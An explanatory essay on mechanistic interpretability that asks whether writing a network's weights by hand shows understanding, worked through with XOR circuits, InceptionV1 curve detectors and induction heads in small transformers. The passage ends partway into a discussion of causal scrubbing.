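# Writing a neural network's weights by hand as a test of understanding it

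## What the test asks and the ideas it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends mostly on a long list of numbers, its weights. People write the code around the weights, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights until the network does some task well. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Someone can look up every one of those weights and still have no idea how the network tells a cat from a dog.

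Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes, and how, from its weights and intermediate values. Researchers in the field have trouble telling when they have succeeded. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that they do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". One practical proposal is to test understanding by writing weights by hand. If you understand how some part of a network works, you should be able to choose its weights without any training and get the same behavior.

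### Neurons, layers and circuits

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products and one more number, the bias. Training sets the bias too, so it counts as one of the weights. The lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* give an example of a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. With inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87.

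The neuron then passes this sum through a fixed function. A very common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Here the sum is 0.87, so the neuron outputs 0.87. With a bias of −0.5 instead, the sum would be −0.13 and the neuron would output 0. Without the bend at zero, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, which cannot compute even some very simple functions.

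Many image classifiers use convolutional layers. A convolution applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so a detector for a pattern works wherever the pattern appears. In a 5×5 convolution, 25 weights link an earlier kind of neuron to a later one, one for each relative position. Activity at a position pushes the later neuron's activation up if the weight there is positive and down if it is negative.

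Most language models use a different design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream at each position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back. Some layers consist of ordinary neurons, which work on each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions. A head calculates how strongly the current position should draw on each earlier one, then adds a mix of their information, weighted accordingly, to the current position's residual stream. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a model that receives "ABABA" and predicts "B", using heads that together locate an earlier A and the token that followed it.

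The vocabulary for parts of a network comes mostly from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). A feature is a quantity that the network computes from its input, often the output of one neuron. Some features correspond to something a person can name, such as a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of features, together with the weights between them, that carries out one identifiable computation.

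### The last of seven arguments

*Zoom In* also describes the test. Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and claimed that some of its neurons were curve detectors. Each one responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, at one orientation. Many researchers doubted that neurons had such clear meanings, so *Zoom In* gives seven arguments for the claim.

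Four of the seven arguments concern what makes the neurons fire. Images optimized to excite them come out as curves, and the photographs that excite them most contain curves. Artificial curves excite them as expected. Rotating a photograph makes one detector gradually stop firing and the detector for the next orientation start. The other three arguments concern the weights. Olah and colleagues could read a curve-detecting algorithm off the weights leading into the detectors. The later features that draw on the detectors, such as circles and spirals, ought to need curves. Finally, in what they called a "cleanroom reimplementation", they set all the weights by hand and got neurons that largely mimic the originals.

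The term comes from software, where engineers rebuild a program from a description of its behavior without seeing the original code. The analogy is loose for circuits, since Olah and colleagues had examined the original weights closely before they wrote their own. The ban on copying still applies, because someone could copy the weights perfectly without understanding them. Hand-written weights therefore have to come from reasoning, a formula or a program, with no training on data.

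Olah and colleagues relied on other arguments besides the seventh. They acknowledged that the detectors might, in rare cases, fire for something other than a curve, and that they did not know the role of many smaller weights in the original circuit. If a hand-written version works without those weights, that is some evidence that they matter little, at least for the inputs tested. The essay also proposes a related check. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

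### Does writing a circuit show that you understand it?

The physicist Richard Feynman's line "What I cannot create, I do not understand" fits the test well. According to Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology*, he left it on his last blackboard at Caltech before his death in 1988. The Caltech Archives has a photograph of the board, titled *Richard Feynman’s blackboard at time of his death* (1988).

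The line makes a narrower claim than it may seem to. Logically it amounts to "what I understand, I can create". It does not follow that what I can create, I understand. Applied to circuits, these are separate claims:

- Whoever understands a circuit can write it.
- Whoever can write a circuit understands it.

If understanding a network brings the ability to write its weights, then a failed attempt exposes a gap in the understanding. Exposing such gaps is probably the most dependable use of the test. In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Carl Craver warns about what he calls filler terms, such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which stand in for an activity nobody has described. When people forget that these words are placeholders, they have only an illusion of understanding. This illusion is hard to keep up while writing weights, because the writer can't enter "encodes"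 in a weight matrix and must give every connection a number, even if it is zero.

Still, failing the test doesn't necessarily show a lack of understanding. A person might know what each part of a circuit contributes and lack only the exact magnitudes. Other standards of understanding don't require construction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve practical goals such as controlling it more precisely. It seems possible to meet that standard for a circuit one could not rebuild.

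The claim that writing a network brings understanding is harder to defend, as the field's early history shows. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of simple threshold units could compute any logical function, given the right connections. The course text *Breaking Through* explains that in 1969 a person who knew the target function could design a multi-layer network for it by hand, but nobody had a broadly effective way to train one. These designers understood the task and their own networks, but they had no trained network to understand. Similarly, the makers of compiled transformers get the weights by translating a program, so they know the mechanism in advance. Writing a network that does a task shows that you know one way of doing it, but a trained network may do it another way.

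### How a mechanism could work and how it does work

Philosophers of science distinguish a how-possibly explanation, which describes a mechanism that could produce some behavior, from a how-actually explanation, which describes the mechanism that does produce it. Craver gives the example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales. They reproduce the human skill of multiplying numbers, but most people do not multiply that way.

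Craver's main case is the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduced the pulse's shape, speed and threshold. They tentatively had a mechanism in mind, in which a few particles moving within the cell membrane controlled the flow of sodium. But they insisted that the equations' success was no evidence for this mechanism, because equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the electrical behavior just as well. Later researchers isolated the actual channels in the membrane, worked out their structure and could intervene on them. Craver thinks this later work turned the model into an explanation because it identified real parts and what they do.

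A hand-written network starts in the same position as those equations. How far it gets beyond that depends on how we compare it with the trained network.

The weakest comparison is output match, where the hand-written network gives the same outputs as the trained one on the inputs tested. Saphra and Wiegreffe would not count this as mechanistic evidence in the narrow technical sense, which requires causal claims about what happens between input and output.

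Internal match asks for more. The intermediate values or the weights of the two networks must also correspond.

In a substitution test, researchers replace part of the trained network with the hand-written version and measure the change in performance. Craver mentions a precedent from neuroscience, "hybrid models", in which experimenters insert a simulation of one part into a living system and check whether the system behaves as before. Because the rest of the trained network supplies the part's inputs and uses its outputs, the researcher can't pick convenient ones. But the substitution test measures the part's effect on the rest of the network, so it may not show how the part produces that effect.

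### Two ways to write XOR

A very small case shows how these comparisons can come apart. XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are two ways to write it with ReLU neurons:

- Sum network: ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)
- Difference network: ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Each formula is a complete set of hand-written weights for a network with two hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output). In the sum network, both hidden neurons give a and b a weight of 1. Their biases are 0 and −1, and the output adds the two neurons' values with weights 1 and −2. In the difference network, the hidden neurons give a and b weights of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and have no bias, and the output adds their values.

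| Inputs a, b | Sum network, hidden values | Sum network, output | Difference network, hidden values | Difference network, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Suppose training had produced the sum network, and a researcher who knew only its outputs on the four binary inputs wrote the difference network. The outputs would match perfectly, but the researcher would have the mechanism wrong. The sum network counts how many inputs are on and cancels the result when the count reaches two. The difference network checks whether one input exceeds the other.

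More testing helps only if it covers the right inputs. For inputs between 0 and 1, the sum network computes 1 − |a + b − 1| and the difference network computes |a − b|. These agree whenever either input is exactly 0 or 1, so a tester could hold one input at 0 or 1, sweep the other through the whole range, and never find a disagreement. At a = b = 0.5, the outputs are 1 and 0, the largest possible difference. This illustrates Craver's point that rival mechanisms can account equally well for a system's normal behavior and still diverge when an experimenter puts the system in non-standard conditions.

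The substitution test might not catch the mistake either. If the XOR circuit sits inside a larger network that only sends it 0s and 1s, swapping one version for the other changes nothing downstream.

Comparing hidden values reveals it, even on binary inputs. The sum network's hidden values are the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the difference network's are not. Editing the weights also reveals it. Removing the second hidden neuron changes the four outputs to 0, 1, 1 and 2 in the sum network, and to 0, 0, 1 and 0 in the difference network.

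*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that internal comparisons always settle the matter this cleanly. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then enumerated its subnetworks and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Across these 85 circuits, they found 45,543 ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' actual values, an average of about 536 per circuit.

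They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for the parts of the network that might compute each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each placement by changing the neurons' values and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had placements that passed perfectly, 159 in total. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates.

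These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. Their interpretations are also coarse, since they reduce each neuron's value to on or off. Writing the weights by hand is much more specific because it requires a number for every connection. Each number can be compared with the trained value, allowing for harmless differences such as the order of the neurons or their scale. (Doubling a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output.) Méloux and colleagues also suggest that an explanation should account for the components it leaves out and give a causal reason for ignoring them, a requirement that applies directly to hand-written circuits.

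## Curve detectors in an image classifier

Olah and colleagues rewrote the curve detectors in InceptionV1 by hand, a much larger task than doing the same for XOR. The circuit leading up to these detectors spans the network's first five layers and has around 50,000 weights. It is still one of the easier parts of a trained network to write by hand, because it is close to the input and its final neurons respond to curves, which a person can draw.

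### What the neurons respond to

The family consists of ten neurons in the fifth layer, mixed3b, and their preferred orientations together cover most of the circle. Brightness, color and texture have little effect on their responses, though the neurons respond slightly more when the two sides of the curve differ in color, and when short lines stick out from the curve like the teeth of a comb. The researchers had several guesses about why the comb-like lines increase the response, but didn't favor any of them.

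Much of the detailed evidence concerns one neuron, number 379. Its value before the ReLU averages about −200 across the dataset, and it fires in about 11% of cases. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired on them. When the neuron fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a curve of the right kind, but weak firing was a less reliable sign of one. Weighted by how strongly the neuron fired, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of its activity. Some of the rest came from faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and some is probably misfiring.

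Drawn curves allow a cleaner test, because the experimenter can vary the radius and the orientation separately. Simple drawings drove the neurons as high as 24 standard deviations above their average. Drawn angles helped to check whether the neurons just respond to edges pointing in roughly the right direction. A neuron does respond when one arm of an angle lies along its preferred curve, but it responds more as the corner becomes rounder. The drawings also exposed a weakness in the neurons, since changes in radius or orientation that are barely visible to a person can shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations. Even a very good copy written from a smooth formula might well lack this sensitivity.

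### From edges to curves

The first layer consists mostly of color-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular orientation. A Gabor filter is a wave inside a bell-shaped window. In the version that suits edges, the weight at position (x, y) is

g(x, y) = exp(−(u² + v²) / 2s²) · sin(2πu / λ)

Here u = x cos θ + y sin θ is the distance across the edge, and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ is the distance along it. The parameter s sets the size of the window, and λ sets the width of the wave. Close to the edge, the weights are positive on one side and negative on the other. Changing θ only rotates the filter. InceptionV1's trained filters are messier than the ones this formula produces.

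The second layer's response depends less on which side of the edge is dark. Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite signs, so if one filter's weighted sum is g, its partner's is −g. A neuron that adds both after the ReLU gets ReLU(g) + ReLU(−g) = |g|, which is large whichever side is dark. This is the same arithmetic as in the difference network for XOR. The third layer joins pieces of edge into lines and very small curves. The fourth layer, mixed3a, contains early curve detectors, which look much like the final ones but have an "echo", a weaker response to curves rotated by 180 degrees. The final detectors, in mixed3b, combine lines and early curves.

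Olah and colleagues looked most closely at the connections from early curve detectors to final ones. A 5×5 grid of weights links each early detector to each final one. When the two have similar orientations, the positive weights trace out the curve, with zeros or small negative weights around it. The final neuron therefore responds to smaller curves that run in the same direction as its own curve at each point along it. When the two have opposing orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. When the orientations differ only slightly, the positive weights are often stronger toward the end of the curve where the early detector fits better. The pattern rotates with the orientation of the final neuron.

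A short formula can reproduce all of these observations, though it is a simplified illustration and not the rule behind the trained weights. In this formula, the weight at a point on the curve is cos(φ − τ), where φ is the early detector's orientation and τ is the curve's orientation at that point, both measured relative to the final detector. Weights away from the curve are 0. For example, suppose τ is 30°, 0° and −30° at three points on the curve.

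| Early detector's orientation φ | Weight at one end (τ = 30°) | Weight in the middle (τ = 0°) | Weight at the other end (τ = −30°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (same as the final detector) | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 30° | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 90° | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 180° (opposite) | −0.87 | −1 | −0.87 |

The bias then determines how closely a curve must match the neuron's preferred orientation for the neuron to fire. If the piece of curve at each of the three points is off by an angle δ, and one early detector fires at each point with a value of 1, the weighted sum is 3 cos δ. A bias of −2.1 therefore silences the neuron once δ exceeds about 45°. The trained neuron, neuron 379, stops firing at roughly the same angle. Some of the images that leave it close to its threshold show curves about 45° off.

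The negative weights also help explain why the final detectors have no echo. Suppose each early detector outputs 1 for its own curve and 0.3 for the opposite one, and the final neuron gives the matching detector a weight of 1 and the opposing one a weight of −1. The neuron's own curve then produces 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The opposite curve produces 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which the ReLU turns into 0.

The curve neurons belong to a branch of the layer that first reduces its input to a smaller number of channels and then applies a 5×5 convolution. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together to get one readable grid, which ignores the ReLU between them. If one of the reduced channels computes ReLU(p − q) and feeds a curve neuron with a weight of 1, then q has a weight of −1 in the multiplied version, so q = 1 on its own should lower the curve neuron's input by 1. In the actual network, the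 channel outputs 0 and the curve neuron's input doesn't change. The grids are therefore a good guide to the circuit but not an exact account of it, and writing new weights by hand tests whether the guide is good enough.

### Writing the weights with a program

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used the main ideas of this algorithm to build an "artificial artificial neural network" from scratch. Chris Olah made the first version and Cammarata expanded it. Olah's tutorial slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), had described it as a reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers, with weights filled in by a small Python program he had written.

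Olah set the values without looking at the original network, though he had been working out since 2018 how its neurons' behavior follows from their weights.

The hand-written network builds shapes in the same order as the trained one. Gabor filters feed simple line-like detectors, which feed detectors for lines and early curves, which feed the final curve detectors. The weights follow a similar rule at every step, with each detector getting positive weights from detectors for simpler shapes that lie along its curve's or line's tangent. Each family of detectors is roughly one neuron copied at different rotations.

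A small program can fill in so many weights because of rotational symmetry. Suppose there are ten early and ten final curve detectors, both evenly spaced around the circle. Each of the 100 pairs has a 5×5 grid of weights, for a total of 2,500 weights. In the cosine formula, the pattern depends only on the angle between the two detectors, and there are only ten such angles. The other 90 grids are rotated versions of those ten, apart from some rounding, because a 5×5 grid doesn't rotate exactly through 36 degrees. Across the whole circuit, this kind of symmetry reduces what someone has to understand by a factor of about 50.

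Symmetry reduces the work less in other circuits. InceptionV1's circuit for dog heads has one pathway that detects heads facing left and a mirrored pathway that detects heads facing right, so working out one pathway explains only one other, compared with nine for the curve detectors. Even with the symmetry, the researchers spent months understanding the curve family, which they had expected to take a week. In 2020 Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and added that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network.

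Unlike the trained detectors, the hand-written ones do not work reliably across many colors and textures. The program's short list of rules also omits the trained circuit's many small connections to other features.

### How close the copy comes

Cammarata and colleagues showed both networks synthetic curves and measured how strongly the neurons fired. The hand-written neurons approximate the natural ones over a range of radii and orientations. If we treat the curve neurons as the circuit's outputs, this is an approximate output match, but it covers only the properties that the program was meant to reproduce. Varying the radius and orientation of a drawn curve can't reveal much about color and texture, where the copy is weaker, just as binary inputs can't distinguish the two XOR networks.

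The case that the hand-written network matches the trained one internally is stronger than it was for XOR, because the researchers had already read the mechanism off the trained weights. Both networks detect edges, then lines, then early curves, then curves, and both use positive weights along the tangent. A curve detector written from geometry alone would have been a how-possibly explanation, since there are many other ways to detect curves. Reading the trained weights gives a reason to think that InceptionV1 uses this one. But a pattern of weights can look sensible and still be too weak or too imprecise to do the job. The hand-written network shows, as reading alone can't, that the pattern is enough to detect curves of different sizes and orientations.

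Neel Nanda reports in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, that the researchers also inserted the hand-coded neurons into the network and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. This result is hard to weigh without numbers. The most useful one would be the loss in performance when the ten neurons are removed. A large loss would make a good recovery strong evidence that later layers can use the hand-written version, whereas if the loss is small, even a poor replacement will recover most of the original performance.

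Testing a more specific prediction would be better than measuring overall accuracy. In an example from Olah's slides, removing the dog-head circuit's detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that face right. For curves, one could replace the detector for a single orientation and check whether the later circle and spiral detectors still respond properly to that part of the shape.

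The main gap in the account is the small weights, which Olah and colleagues could not explain. They saw no sign in these weights of a second cause of firing. Some could be leftovers of training that do nothing useful. Others could help the detectors cope with color and texture, which would help explain why a network written without them handles both badly. Researchers could check this directly by setting only the small weights to zero in the trained network and repeating the tests on drawn curves and photographs. If the detectors kept working on drawings but got worse on photographs, the hand-written circuit would correctly explain how the network handles shape, but not everything the neurons do.

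Nanda's list of related open problems includes how well people can hand-code curve detectors with color and how much of the original performance they can recover. He also suggests applying causal scrubbing to the curve algorithm. This method replaces values inside the network with values from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, then checks whether the network still behaves the same way. He expects this to be difficult for images because precisely controlled inputs are much harder to create.

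### Curves that no single neuron detects

The ten curve neurons in mixed3b are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations they cover. The researchers knew that the layer also contains "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, and thought that these helped to fill the gaps. But a double curve neuron's value doesn't show which of the two curves is present, so it is unclear how later layers could distinguish them.

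Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for features spread across several neurons, using a tool called a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's list of neuron values x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction (a particular combination of neurons), each f measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant vector. Training penalizes the total size of the f values, so most of them are zero for any input. Gorton trained the autoencoder for mixed3b on the branch that contains the curve neurons and gave it eight times as many features as the branch has neurons.

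Some of the resulting features closely match the known curve neurons. Others fill several of the gaps by responding to curves at orientations where no single neuron does. Gorton checked this with the same kind of drawn curves the earlier researchers had used.

One of the double curve neurons, number 359, split mainly into three features. Two were ordinary curve detectors, one for each orientation, and the third was another double curve detector. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties. As the penalty rose, the double curve feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single curve features rose. This is consistent with Gorton's suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because changing the penalty also changes which descriptions the autoencoder tends to learn.

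Earlier layers showed similar patterns. A second-layer neuron that the original researchers could not categorize broke up into features for brightness gradients, color contrast and edges. Some of the unexplained weights in the curve circuit may be hard to read because they connect to neurons that detect several features at once, but Gorton did not test that idea. Gorton describes the study as a very early report that relies on examples and does not make a systematic case for a general trend.

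Gorton's results support the idea behind the hand-written network but count against comparing it with the trained network neuron by neuron. A program that writes one detector for every orientation produces a regular family, and the trained network looks more like that family once the missing features are included. Some of those features have no neuron of their own, though, so a replacement for the whole family would have to write them into neurons that also have other functions, without disrupting those functions.

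## Induction heads in small transformers

One of the first circuits that researchers worked out in transformers lets a model use information from much earlier in a text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found it in small language models with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. If a text contains "A B" and A appears again, the circuit raises the probability that B comes next. Suppose a text mentions Mr. Dursley and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The name consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so after the second "urs" the circuit favors "ley".

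The researchers named the head that makes this prediction an induction head, after inductive reasoning. The rule works for any tokens A and B. When the researchers gave a model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, its induction heads still attended to the right positions, although random sequences are very unlike ordinary text.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to (draw on) tokens that came right after earlier copies of the current token. Its output must also raise the probability of the token it attends to. Any weights that produce this behavior meet the definition, so meeting it doesn't show which mechanism the head uses.

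### Why it takes two heads

In the sequence "A B C A", the circuit has to find B from the last position. At first, the residual stream at B's position holds only the token B and its place in the sequence, not the token before it. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, copies the preceding token into each position. The induction head, in the second layer, can then compare the current token, A, with these copies to find B's position.

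Elhage and colleagues describe each head with two matrices. If xᵢ is the residual stream at position i, then

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

output(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

The query-key matrix, W_QK, determines where the head attends by scoring how well the query, xᵢ, from position i matches the key from each position j, which is either i itself or an earlier position. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results over all those positions, so the weights for each position i add up to 1. The output-value matrix, W_OV, determines the value, which is what the head copies from each position it attends to.

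A second-layer head can use the output of a first-layer head in its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these three cases Q-, K- and V-composition. The induction head uses K-composition, because the previous-token head changes the keys that the induction head's queries are matched against.

### The circuit for "A B C A"

To write this circuit by hand, give each position a residual stream of 13 numbers, in four slots:

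- **Current token:** three numbers, one each for A, B and C.
- **Position:** four numbers, one for each place in the sequence.
- **Previous token:** three numbers, all 0 at the start.
- **Prediction:** three numbers, all 0 at the start.

The first two slots are "one-hot", meaning that one number is 1 and the others are 0. The previous-token head's query-key matrix uses only the position slot:

| Attending from | To position 1 | To position 2 | To position 3 | To position 4 |
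|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Its output-value matrix copies the current-token slot of the attended position into the previous-token slot, with weights of 1.

The induction head's query-key matrix compares the current token with the previous-token slots:

| Current token | Preceded by A | Preceded by B | Preceded by C | At position 1 |
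|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

Its output-value matrix copies the attended token into the prediction slot, again with weights of 1. All other entries in the four matrices are 0. Running the circuit gives these values for the last position:

| Position | Token | Previous-token slot | Score from position 4 | Attention from position 4 |
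|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | B | A | 10 | 0.9999 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.00005 |

The attention on B is e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 3) ≈ 22,026 / 22,029 ≈ 0.9999. The previous-token head doesn't put all its attention on one token either, but its errors are too small to change this figure. If the final layer multiplies the prediction slot by 10 before its own softmax, B gets a probability of about 0.9999.

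The column of −10s fixes a problem that is easy to miss when describing the circuit in words. Position 1 has no previous token, but its attention weights must still add up to 1, so the previous-token head attends to position 1 itself and marks the first A as preceded by A. Without the −10s, positions 1 and 2 both score 10, and the circuit predicts A and B about equally.

Elhage and colleagues' models avoid the problem because every text begins with a special start token. The written circuit then doesn't need the −10s, and B's position gets about 99.98% of the attention among five positions. The trained induction heads attend to the start token, and do nothing, when the current token has not appeared before. A fixed score of 5 for the start token would roughly reproduce this, giving it about 97% of the attention among five positions when nothing matches and less than 1% when something does.

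A different circuit, which uses Q-composition, gives the same answer. The first head could find the earlier A by matching tokens and copy its position, 1, to the end of the sequence. The second head could then attend to position 1 + 1 = 2 and copy B. According to the illustrated guide *Induction heads*, this circuit can't work in models that use positions only to calculate attention, because their heads can't copy positions. The guide's author thought that a transformer might be able to work the positions out again, but knew of no evidence that any does. In models where heads can copy positions, telling which circuit a model uses requires looking inside it, as with the two XOR networks.

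### Comparing the written weights with trained ones

If a trained network uses the K-composition circuit, its weights should contain the same diagonals as the tables above. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) checked this in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, using a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. They trained it on lists of items and their labels. Each list was followed by one of its items, and the network had to give that item's label. Trained networks store tokens and positions as arbitrary-looking vectors, so the researchers multiplied the weights by those vectors to get tables indexed by token and position.

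A single diagonal dominated the table for each layer. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second matched the current token with the token the first head had retrieved, and the output layer predicted the token the second head had retrieved. The rest of each table looked like noise, some of it from the random starting weights and the randomness of training. This is a close internal match, and the tables cover every possible input, but the network had only this one task to learn.

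The comparison is rougher for language models. Elhage and colleagues' models had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a table covering every pair of tokens would have about 2.5 billion entries. They summarized each table by its eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions it doesn't turn. A matrix that matches or copies tokens perfectly is a positive multiple of the identity matrix, so all its eigenvalues are positive. On a scale of how positive the eigenvalues are, the induction heads scored near the top for both matching and copying. This is good evidence that the heads match and copy tokens, but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the probability of some tokens that it should copy.

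A software bug made the same paper's original account of its induction heads too simple. The heads had seemed to rely on just one first-layer head. After fixing the bug, the researchers found that two of them also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, and they added a correction to the paper.

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) wrote out matrices for a task in which the next token is less certain. Each sequence had two or three possible tokens and its own random table of probabilities for which token follows which. Their circuit has the same two heads and splits its attention evenly among all positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token. In "A B A C A B A", B has followed A twice and C once, so the circuit outputs 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C.

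The best prediction differs slightly from these proportions. With three possible tokens, it adds one to each count, which gives 1/2 for B, 1/3 for C and 1/6 for A, though the difference fades in longer sequences. The final softmax causes another problem because its inputs should be logarithms of probabilities. With the output weight of 10 that worked for "A B C A", it would turn 2/3 into about 0.96. Edelman and colleagues approximated the logarithm with a straight line, and they report that this can get close to the best possible performance.

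By the end of training, the attention patterns of their transformers consistently matched the written circuit. Earlier in training, the first layer developed a bias toward attending to tokens an odd number of positions back, although only the previous token is useful. The researchers' mathematical analysis of a simplified model showed the same bias, so the way training works explains at least this departure from the written weights.

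### Training only a few numbers

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, fixed the structure of an induction head by hand and trained only its strengths. The attention part of the model has two adjustable numbers, one for the previous-token score and one for the match score, and its output goes to a trained classifier. The circuit for "A B C A" is the attention part with both numbers set to 10, apart from the correction for position 1.

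Reddy compared the two-number model with a full two-layer attention network on a task with eight item-label pairs and 32 possible labels. The full network improved slowly and then jumped to almost perfect accuracy on new items. In the slow phase it had learned to pick a label from the sequence more or less at random, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. The two-number model made the same sudden jump. It also reproduced how the data affect whether the network uses the sequence or memorizes labels. For example, both rely more on the sequence when there are more classes of items to memorize. The model therefore accounts for how the behavior develops during training as well as for the final outputs. The match isn't perfect, though. A version with a third number, for attention to labels in general, had a shorter slow phase than the full network.

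Muşat and colleagues derived the structure rather than choosing it as Reddy did. They used a simplified transformer with 28D² weights (114,688 for D = 64), where D is the length of the vectors for tokens and positions. They proved that 19 numbers determine all the weights throughout training if the weights start at zero, every step uses the whole data distribution, and the data have no preferred direction. In experiments, the three of these numbers that ended up largest together make an induction head. Training only those three gave very similar results and was slightly faster.

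Other researchers have derived induction heads under different assumptions. According to Muşat and colleagues, Nichani, Damian and Lee's *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) showed that a similar transformer can learn to continue random sequences like Edelman's if it is trained in stages. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) proves that when the next token depends on several earlier ones, training produces a generalized induction head, which chooses the earlier tokens to match by balancing how informative they are against the complexity of the model.

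Even with these derivations, a trained network may not have the circuit someone would write by hand. In a follow-up, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Musat, Pimentel and colleagues trained transformers with three layers and one head per layer. An induction head needs two heads in different layers, so the circuit could form in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. A hand-written circuit could therefore work but use different layers from the trained one. The starting weights determined which circuit formed, but not in a simple way. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a large starting value for a weight that belongs to one of the other circuits.

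The same study looked at a two-step task, in which the network finds the token that followed A, then the token that followed that one. The trained circuits contained the necessary parts plus extra "aiding" directions in the weights, which a minimal hand-written circuit would leave out. These directions raised accuracy slightly by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens.

### How much the simple account explains in ordinary text

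Real text gives a network many more patterns to use than these artificial tasks do. *Causal Scrubbing*, the Redwood Research method that Nanda suggested for the curve detectors, can measure how much of a trained model's performance an explanation accounts for. Researchers replace values inside the model with values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the change shouldn't matter.

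*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a language model with two attention layers of eight heads each. This model uses positions only to calculate attention, which rules out the circuit that copies positions. The researchers identified two induction heads and tested them on web text, at tokens after which induction is particularly helpful. At these tokens, the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when the two heads received a different, randomly chosen text. The heads therefore contribute 0.053, and an explanation's score is the share of this contribution that the model keeps under that explanation.

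The simple account makes three claims about the induction heads:

- Their queries depend only on the current token.
- Their keys depend only on the previous token, by way of the previous-token head.
- Their values depend only on the token at the attended position.

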